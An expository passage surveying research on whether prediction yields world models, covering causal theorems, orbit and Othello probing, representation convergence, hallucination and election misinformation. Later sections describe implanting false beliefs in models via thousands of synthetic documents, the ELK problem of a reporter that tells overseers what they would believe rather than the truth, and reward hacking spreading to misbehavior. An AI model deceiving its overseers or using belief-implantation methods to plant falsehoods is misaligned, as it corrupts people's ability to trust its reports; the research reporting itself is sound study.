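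The result has no exceptions between the first and second layers: observation alone never determines the outcomes of all interventions, as Ibeling and Icard (2021) state in their own version in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. The proof constructs a rival for any given model. If some variables influence others, the rival replaces these influences with one hidden factor that sets every variable in the observed proportions, as in the last row of the table. If no variable influences any other, the rival adds an influence that does not show up in the observations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* describes a version with no randomness, in which causal accounts agree on an individual's whole history but disagree about an intervention.

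The difference between experiments and counterfactuals matters for questions of blame and harm. In a perfect trial, half the patients who take a drug might recover, and so might half of those who don't. This could happen because the drug affects nobody, or because 10% of patients recover only if they take it and another 10% recover only if they don't. Ibeling and Icard use a pair of models like these to show that even unlimited experiments may not reveal whether a treatment ever harmed anyone.

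The theorem implies that some causal questions will go unanswered, not that all of them will. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible because researchers can add assumptions. Someone who knows that X came before Y can rule out "Y causes X", though a hidden factor could still affect both. Ibeling and Icard mention a case in which stronger assumptions make observation alone enough to learn the whole model: no hidden factor affects more than one variable, each effect is a linear function of its causes, and the random variation does not follow a bell curve.

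Lange and Kording (2025) conclude in *Causality in the human niche* that scale is not enough for learning about causes. More data on who smokes and who gets cancer won't show whether smoking causes cancer or some hidden trait causes both. Answering that takes expert knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of experiments. Language models get some data of this kind because their training text describes many experiments. That helps with causal questions that people have already tested, and with others that follow from those.

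### What success at many tasks guarantees

Some theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that sees part of its environment and then makes a decision. The agent's regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible one. Someone can change the environment by setting a variable to a fixed value, shifting it, or choosing at random among such changes. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions.

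Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, an agent that makes the best decision under every such change must have learned the true causal model. More precisely, anyone who knew all its decisions could work out which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions are still enough to recover an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links and whose errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret.

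The two coins show how the proof works. Suppose the agent wins a point for guessing Y correctly. With probability p, someone sets X to 1; otherwise, they set Y to 0. If X causes Y, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.9p, so the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when p passes 5/9. If Y causes X, the chance is 0.5p, so guessing 1 is never better. An agent that always guesses as well as possible must therefore behave differently in the two worlds, and we can calculate the 0.9 from the value of p at which it switches.

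This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent already succeeds under interventions, which are the tests that separate the rival models. If the training data and the agent's inductive bias don't lead it to the right causal model, training won't produce such an agent. Accuracy on the training distribution doesn't show that the agent succeeds under interventions.

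The premise is also very demanding, because the agent must do well under changes to every variable in the environment, including those it cannot see, and under every random mixture of these changes. Richens and Everitt expect that success under fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much. The proofs also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so they apply to a doctor who only assesses a patient's risk, but not to one who treats the patient. Richens and Everitt think they could remove this restriction.

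*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act on their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in. Each action moves the environment from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Its failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance, across all goals with up to n steps.

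The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. One is to try a certain action n times and see a certain result at most k times; the other is to see it more than k times. An agent that is good at such goals will choose the likelier one, so the value of k at which it changes its mind indicates how probable the result is. If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

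√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent handles goals of up to 101 steps with a failure rate of 10%, the theorem limits the error to about 0.07 for a result with a probability of 0.5. For a result with a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent might therefore treat a rare result as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues note this weakness for rare transitions, which fits the log-loss arithmetic for rare cases.

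The conditions can be looser in practice. In a simulated world with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

Long goals are essential to the result. An agent that is perfect at goals it must achieve with its very next action need not have a world-model at all, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. (A forecaster that states accurate probabilities for each step reveals them directly, at least for the states and actions it has been right about.)

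If the coins X and Y land in the same time step, and no action sets just one of them, an agent could achieve every goal, however long, as well as possible and still have the direction of causation between them backwards. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments, as in the 2024 theorem, requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. They also say their theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour encodes a world-model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

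Two papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state of the world, and requires less general ability from them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on the agent's worst failure with a limit on its average regret, which is closer to what developers can measure.

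Nayebi also states the limits of such results. When part of the world is hidden, different hidden workings can produce the same behaviour on every goal up to a given length. If an agent bets perfectly on whether something will happen, but only at even odds, its choices reveal only whether the probability is above or below one half. Offering the same bet at many different odds recovers the probability itself. Even knowing exactly what every action would do does not, in general, settle counterfactuals.

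These theorems guarantee only that an agent knows the parts of the world that bear on the tested tasks. In the 2024 theorem, those parts are the variables that influence the agent's score, directly or through other variables. The agent can be wrong about anything else without lowering its score. Nayebi similarly observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent's internal states must draw a distinction that its goals never test. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks trained only to predict acquire more of a world-model than they need.

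### Duhem, Quine and the appeal to simplicity

Philosophers reached similar conclusions without the mathematics. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because scientists need many other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers searched for another unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist and the error was in Newton's theory of gravity.

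The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. If somebody points out that the tides are higher at new and full moon, the wrecker who thinks that a breathing giant causes the tides can reply that the giant breathes more deeply then. He can then make his tide table more accurate while still believing in the giant.

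The usual reply is that we should prefer the simplest of the rival explanations. Each new habit of the giant is an extra assumption with no other support, while gravity explains both the tides and the planets' orbits. Scientists reject most far-fetched rivals for reasons like this, and some theories of induction build the preference into the prior, the probabilities a reasoner starts with. A learner with a suitable preference for simplicity can therefore do much better than the worst cases in the theorems.

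But the learner brings this preference to the data, and it can be mistaken. In the orbit example, a pull that grows in proportion to distance is arguably the simpler law, yet real planets follow something very close to the inverse-square law. In the coin example, simplicity cannot decide between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", because each account is the other with the names swapped. A learner also cannot always check whether its preference is a good one. Ibeling and Icard prove that if an assumption is strong enough to settle all counterfactual questions from observations and experiments, no amount of observation or experiment can verify it.

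## What trained predictors learn about the world behind the data

A network may not learn the true account of the world even when its training data favour it. To find out what networks learn, researchers have trained them on systems that people understand completely, such as simulated planets and board games, and examined how the networks make their predictions.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

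In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects on Earth. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did also learns Newton's law.

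They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. The network had 109 million parameters and learned from 20 billion tokens. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

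In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future path depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together are called the state. A network with a Newtonian world-model should therefore use the state when it learns something new about orbits. Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to check this. They invented a quantity that depends only on the state, calculated it for 100 points on different orbits, and fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the network on those 100 examples. The copy then estimated the quantity at points it had no examples for. They repeated this with 100 invented quantities, using a fresh copy each time.

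The researchers checked which points the copies gave similar values, rather than marking each estimate right or wrong, because a hundred examples don't determine a quantity everywhere else. Whatever the quantity, a copy with a Newtonian world-model should give nearly the same value to two planets in nearly the same state, and usually different values to planets in very different states. The researchers compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The orbit network fell far short of the oracle, often giving similar values to planets in very different states and different values to planets in similar ones.

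Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it estimated the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its estimates implied. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and three left out distance. With an oracle's estimates, the search found Newton's law all five times.

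Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a collection of rules of thumb instead of one law. But the five formulas need not correspond to five laws inside the network. If the network's estimates follow no simple formula, the search will probably return a different odd formula for each sample.

Missing information about the masses doesn't explain the failure. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have learned it from the orbits, but the fine-tuning data included two force values from each test system, which is enough to work out the effect of the masses. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and again got a wrong law, in which the force shrank exponentially with distance. Unlike the circular orbit that fits two force laws, ellipses of many shapes and sizes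 favour the inverse-square law, but the network could predict them without learning it.

### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the network lacked three inductive biases, none of which involves gravity. One is spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and treated every value as a separate word, so the network began training with no information about which values were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined how the network represented positions internally, a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. A network that cannot measure distances well can hardly compute a force that depends on them. Representing coordinates as ordinary numbers solves this problem.

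Using ordinary numbers instead of rounded ones creates another problem, though, because small errors build up at each step until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Vafa and colleagues had found that ordinary numbers worked less well than rounded ones. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. They call this bias spatial stability. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than rounded ones at every training set size they tried.

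The improved network still learned Kepler's account. When it received 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but recovered the force less well (about 0.9). The missing bias was temporal locality, the assumption that what happens next depends only on the immediate past. When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

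This effect of context length makes sense. Over a short time step, a planet's next position is roughly its current position plus its last displacement and a small correction proportional to the force. A network given only two positions needs something like that correction to predict well, while one given 100 can fit a curve through them and extend it.

These results show that a general-purpose transformer can learn Newtonian forces by predicting orbits, but not that accurate prediction leads to learning them. The networks that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately than the one that computed forces, so a developer choosing on accuracy would have kept a network that fitted ellipses. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. They conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world-model. Their experiment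 supports this, though what has to be added to prediction can be as general as a preference for local explanations.

The evidence that the network learned forces is also narrower than the evidence that Vafa's network did not learn them. All the simulated suns pulled equally strongly, so the force depended on position alone. A probe can detect the force in the activations without showing that the network would use it in a new task. The ellipse network described its training data correctly, since those orbits were ellipses, but it would go wrong if a third body pulled the planet off its ellipse.

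### The board inside an Othello model

Some of the best evidence that predictors learn real structure comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT-style network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without receiving a picture of the board. Using probes on the network's activations, the experimenters could determine with high accuracy whether each square was black, white or empty. By changing the activations to represent a different board, they could also change the network's predicted moves, so the network was using this information.

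The original experiment needed non-linear probes. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that this was because the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes work well when they are trained to detect those categories instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven families of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reports further support for the claim that they learn the board.

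Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result when they applied the inductive bias probe to five types of network trained on Othello. Each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. But different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the fine-tuned networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had recovered "enough of" the board to do what its training rewarded. The theorems of Richens and colleagues guarantee only this kind of partial knowledge.

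The two sets of findings are compatible, because a network can encode the board and use it to choose moves without relying on all of it when it learns a new task. The partial knowledge was still useful. After fine-tuning, the transformer trained to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that learned this task from scratch.

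### Whether large models come to share one picture of the world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They reason that each extra task rules out some ways of representing the world, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best of those that remain. If this is right, good prediction across enough tasks would tend to produce a correct world-model.

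One study compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures. For each picture and its caption, it found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly and the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. It then counted how many of those pictures and captions belonged to the same pairs. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, the most capable were also the most alike.

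Several groups have since tested how much of this agreement is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly by chance, because their representations contain more numbers and researchers can pick the best match from more layers. Gröger and colleagues measured the scores of unrelated pairs by shuffling the captions, then corrected for this effect. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the whole layout of two representations, but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks' representations are becoming more similar in which things they place close together, but they found little evidence that the overall layouts converge.

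Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, so a picture's nearest neighbour was often not very similar to it. When they searched among 15 million pairs instead, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. A vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches it with a car of the same make. The two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Among recent language models, those that do better on reasoning tests also do not agree more with vision models, contrary to the original trend.

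Part of this dispute is about how strict a test of agreement should be. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand, so the larger search tests for finer agreement. They also show that correcting for picking the best layer can itself remove the trend in overall layout. They still consider it an open question whether overall layouts converge.

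Networks can also be alike for reasons unrelated to the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, networks with random parameters were more similar (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Gröger and colleagues found that the study's measure of overall layout is prone to inflation, so the exact figures may mislead, but any similarity between untrained networks must come from their design.

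*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. This seems right. If vision and language models both separate cars from cats, the difference is probably real. But models that learn from overlapping data with similar designs can also share mistakes, as the leading language models do on some simple questions. Where the data leave a question open, agreement between models may show only that they have the same inductive bias.

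### Whether better prediction helps an agent act

Developers have begun training AI agents to predict the result of each action, hoping this will help them act more effectively. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a 7-billion-parameter language model, mainly in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. They rewarded one version of the agent for predictions that resembled the true outcome, a second for predictions that resembled an outcome from elsewhere in the data, and a third according to a coin flip.

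| Training | Accurate predictions | Success on a single try | Tasks solved within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on true outcomes more than tripled the agent's rate of success on a single try, but an agent trained on wrong outcomes made about nine-tenths of the same gain, even though its predictions got much worse. These agents chose each action from a list. When the agents had to write their own actions, the one trained on true outcomes succeeded on 9% of single tries, compared with more than 14% for each of the other two.

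Much of the gain probably came from fixing simpler faults. Before training, 63% of the agent's steps produced no action the game could carry out, and about a quarter repeated an earlier cycle. All three kinds of training cut the share of steps without a usable action to below 20% and the share that repeated a cycle to below 4%.

The audit doesn't show that agents don't need a world-model. Training on true outcomes improved prediction in ALFWorld by only 11 percentage points. In a second game, ScienceWorld, it raised accuracy from 37% to 72%, but success on a single try rose only from 0.7% to 1.7%, and tasks that hard for the agent reveal little about what would help it. Che and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a Rubik's cube study, in which training a model to predict the cube's true state improved its internal representation of the cube, and models with better representations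 gained more from later training. The audit does show that when an agent improves after learning to predict, better prediction may not be the reason.

### Models that have read the textbooks

The orbit and Othello networks were trained only on coordinates or moves, whereas a frontier language model's training data includes many textbooks that state Newton's law, along with worked problems that apply it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three such models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of those positions, and asked it to fill in the missing values. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting a sun but did not say that the ten numbers were forces.

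Within one solar system the masses are fixed, so the force is a constant divided by the square of the distance, and a single force value determines the constant. Most of the estimates were still poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. The models could certainly have stated the law, but they did not apply it to this problem.

This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The three models tested date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The test was also small, and a person might miss the pattern too without being told that the numbers were forces. For textbook physics, a language model depends less on its inductive bias than the orbit network did, because its training text contains the law. Language models also learn some structure that is mostly implicit in their training text. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction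 to Understanding*, note that researchers generally accept that these models represent parts of speech and grammatical relations, and that these representations affect what the models write.

The results on small models probably apply best to subjects where nobody has yet written down the right theory. Serre and Pavlick discuss Centaur, a large model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicts new participants' choices better than the classical theories do, but critics found that it sometimes predicts accurately without any information about the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. People do not decide that way, so Centaur can predict a choice correctly without having captured how the person made it.

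## False beliefs about particular facts

A language model's training text contains millions of facts that can't be derived from a general theory, such as birthdays and voter registration deadlines. A model can understand a great deal about the world and still get one of these facts wrong, though not always because it holds a false belief. One such error hardly changes its average score.

### False beliefs and false reports

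Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. After "Most people use only ten percent of their", the best prediction is "brain". The claim is a myth, and a model that correctly predicts the word may still represent the claim as false in its internal activations. Fine-tuning removes many popular myths from a model's answers, but it also rewards false answers that human raters believe are true.

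Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal state may represent the theft, but the footage it predicts looks normal. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

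Developers can train the reporter only on cases where they think they know the answer. One possible reporter translates what the system internally represents. Another predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers whenever the person is right, and differ only when something, such as the picture, fools the person. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that even if the training answers contain no mistakes, training does not favor the first, truthful reporter over the second. If the answers do contain mistakes, the second reporter reproduces them and scores higher.

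Researchers can sometimes detect a difference between what a model writes and what it represents internally. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then had it process answers that treated the statements as true. They applied a "Jacobian lens", which converts activations in a model's middle layers into words associated with them. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up far more often than when the prompt contained no false statement. They had also trained a copy of the model to accept whatever facts its prompt contained. When this copy processed the same answers, those words came up about as rarely as for true statements.

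This is good evidence that the original model represented the statements as false. It is weaker evidence that the copy believed them, since a model might disbelieve something without the lens producing a word for it. Sutradhar and Roger could also check their method only because they knew which statements were false, and someone watching the vault's camera would not know that.

### Facts that appear once or never

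In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently are called hallucinations.

Birthdays have no pattern, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict one it hasn't seen. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the best a model can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365. Its log loss on the date is then ln 365, or about 5.9 nats, and no model with the same data could expect to do better. The model has no false belief about the birthday, but if it writes a date, it picks one according to those probabilities and will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. If asked three times, it will probably give three different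 dates.

Alan Turing devised a method that can estimate how often new text will mention people who are absent from a model's training text. Suppose the training text contains ten statements of birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two obscure people. Two of the ten statements concern someone who appears only once, so the next statement has an estimated 20% chance of being about somebody new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. The model may have memorised both obscure birthdays perfectly, but the share of people who appear only once still indicates how much is missing from the text.

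Let N be the number of training statements, s the singleton rate, and k the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a base model (one that has only been through pre-training) is at least

s − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It takes all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/k and compares their total probability with how often they occur in the text.

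With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the limit is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. By the theorem, some calibrated model would also have an error rate of about 20%, so the limit is close to the best achievable. With only ten statements, the third term is greater than 1, so the formula gives no guarantee.

The proof links writing true statements to recognising them. A language model can work as a classifier if we count an answer as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/k. This classifier has some error rate e on an equal mix of true statements and random errors. Kalai and colleagues show that, for questions like the birthday one, the model's error rate when it writes answers is at least 2e − 2/k − δ. No classifier can pick out the true birthday of a person it has no data on, so e cannot be small if there are many such people.

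A model can avoid the limit by being badly calibrated. One that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is a poor match for text in which people state birthdays. Pre-training discourages poor calibration, because a model with a large δ could lower its log loss just by rescaling its probabilities. So in this case, training a model to predict text well is partly why it writes falsehoods. The result doesn't extend to every AI system. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a fixed database of answers, and output "I don't know" for everything else.

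Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't do this enough, because developers want high scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined are scored this way. On such a test, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the zero for "I don't know".

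Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. A model with 60% confidence in its answer then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it does better to abstain and score zero. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.6, so it should answer. Their claim that current tests keep hallucinations going is based on an argument about incentives, and they did not train models under the two kinds of scoring to compare them.

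The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors. In an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the documents can produce, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating only if it wrote something that Wikipedia doesn't contain. If Wikipedia gives a wrong date and the model repeats it, the model hasn't hallucinated in this sense, but it can more plausibly be said to have a false belief than a model that is guessing.

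### Facts that have changed since training

Suppose all of a model's training data gives a state's voter registration deadline as 30 days before an election. After the data ends, the legislature changes the deadline to 15 days. The model's answer of 30 days is now wrong but still fits all its data, and fitting the data more closely would only make the model more confident in it. If the legislature had made the change just before the data ended, a few pages would state the new deadline and thousands would still state the old one.

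Voting rules are hard for AI to get right because they differ between states, counties and even precincts, and change with every election cycle (States United, *AI and Elections*). Several groups tested chatbots on these rules before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The largest test was for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder describes it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The researchers put common Google searches to seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

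The test also covered questions about candidates and their policies. Across all the questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. Errors depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors.

The 13.9% for voting logistics includes both outdated claims and claims that were never true. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) counts the two separately. Of the answers to its general questions in English, 6% were outdated, 6% were inaccurate and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. On that evidence, only about half of the answers that could seriously mislead a voter were outdated. Results also depend heavily on the questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which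 nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but that study covered election news in general.

### Facts implanted by further training

Experimenters can also replace one fact in a trained model and see how this affects its other beliefs. Slocum and colleagues, who trained the model that recommends baking cakes at 450°F, implanted 24 false facts, mostly in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. For each one, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the false fact were true. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In one case, the documents said that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment in August 2022 removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when in fact 59% had voted against it.

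The models also used the false facts to answer questions only indirectly related to them. Researchers asked the cake model to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A model trained on a false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars. The beliefs carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Models trained on paraphrases of a single text, rather than on varied documents, stated the false fact just as readily when asked directly but used it much less in related reasoning.

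Most of the beliefs persisted when challenged. The researchers told the Kansas model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, but it still answered that the amendment had passed. When a second model argued against the implanted facts over four turns, the trained models often defended them, citing invented details from the documents. Longer reasoning didn't overturn the beliefs either. Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Falsehoods that contradict basic science were easier to overturn.

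A control condition shows why the researchers used several tests of belief. Instead of training the model, they gave it a persuasive prompt saying that the false fact was true. The prompted model used the fact in other tasks, and a standard probe for truth classified the falsehood as true, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Neither the probe nor the related tasks could have distinguished this from a stable belief. A stricter probe, trained on many implanted true and false facts at once, detected most of the trained falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Detecting a falsehood does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often and the probe may have responded to those words.

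*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that deciding whether a model has acquired an implanted belief is as hard as deciding what any model believes. The model might be playing a role, or might hold the belief in only some contexts. Slocum and colleagues partly address the worry about role-play. They told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It dropped the pretence much more often than the trained models dropped their implanted beliefs, except for the least plausible ones.

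In another experiment, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. When asked, the model could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy, yet training on them implanted the plausible falsehoods almost as well as before. The model did not adopt the false belief when the researchers trained it on synthetic conversations while instructing it to pretend that the falsehood was true.

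Models typically came to believe a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions in a modern pre-training set. But these documents were concentrated at the end of training, so we can't infer how many false web pages would have the same effect.

Standard tests of ability may not reveal that a model has been trained on a false fact. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B on one false fact each. The copies' scores on three common tests of knowledge, science and mathematics differed from the original's by no more than random variation. But the training had also done wider damage that those tests didn't detect. The copies were much worse than the original at telling real things from invented ones such as the "Ondari River".

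The copy that accepts facts from its prompt kept most of this ability. Sutradhar and Roger trained it on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact stated at the top of each document, and then gave it false facts it had not seen before. The original model treated these new facts as its own knowledge in 9% of answers to simple questions, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged repeatedly, though, the trained copy gave up its beliefs more easily than the copies trained on a single fact.

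Implanted beliefs may also affect a model's answers without changing how it learns. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this with beliefs about reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. Training a model to reward hack can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. The experimenters tried to prevent this misbehavior by implanting a belief before the training, but failed.

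### What search and reasoning can correct

A system that can look things up can easily fix many of these errors. A chatbot that finds the state's current election page doesn't need to remember the registration deadline. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web in response to 92% of test questions about the midterms, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 95%. Search can also override an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues found that their models abandoned the false fact far more often when given a simulated search result stating the truth than when someone argued with them.

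However, the researchers gave an unmodified model a search result stating the falsehood. For most kinds of fact, it adopted the falsehood about as often as the trained models had adopted the truth. Search therefore helps only to the extent that the pages it finds are correct. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. Many of the guides' errors came from cited websites that had apparently used AI to produce their content. ChatGPT's guide for an address in Missouri included a Senate race that did not exist.

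The products in Gardner's test cited about ten sources per answer on average, so access to sources did not prevent the errors she reports. A chatbot may find an accurate page about the wrong county or last year's election. It may also fail to run a needed search, most likely when it has high confidence in an outdated answer.

Reasoning corrects a different set of errors, those where the question contains everything needed for the answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one. Reasoning can't produce a stranger's birthday, and reasoning from a false premise can make the conclusion worse. When the cake model estimates a bakery's costs, its arithmetic may be perfect, but the estimate can still be wrong if it relies on a false belief about baking.

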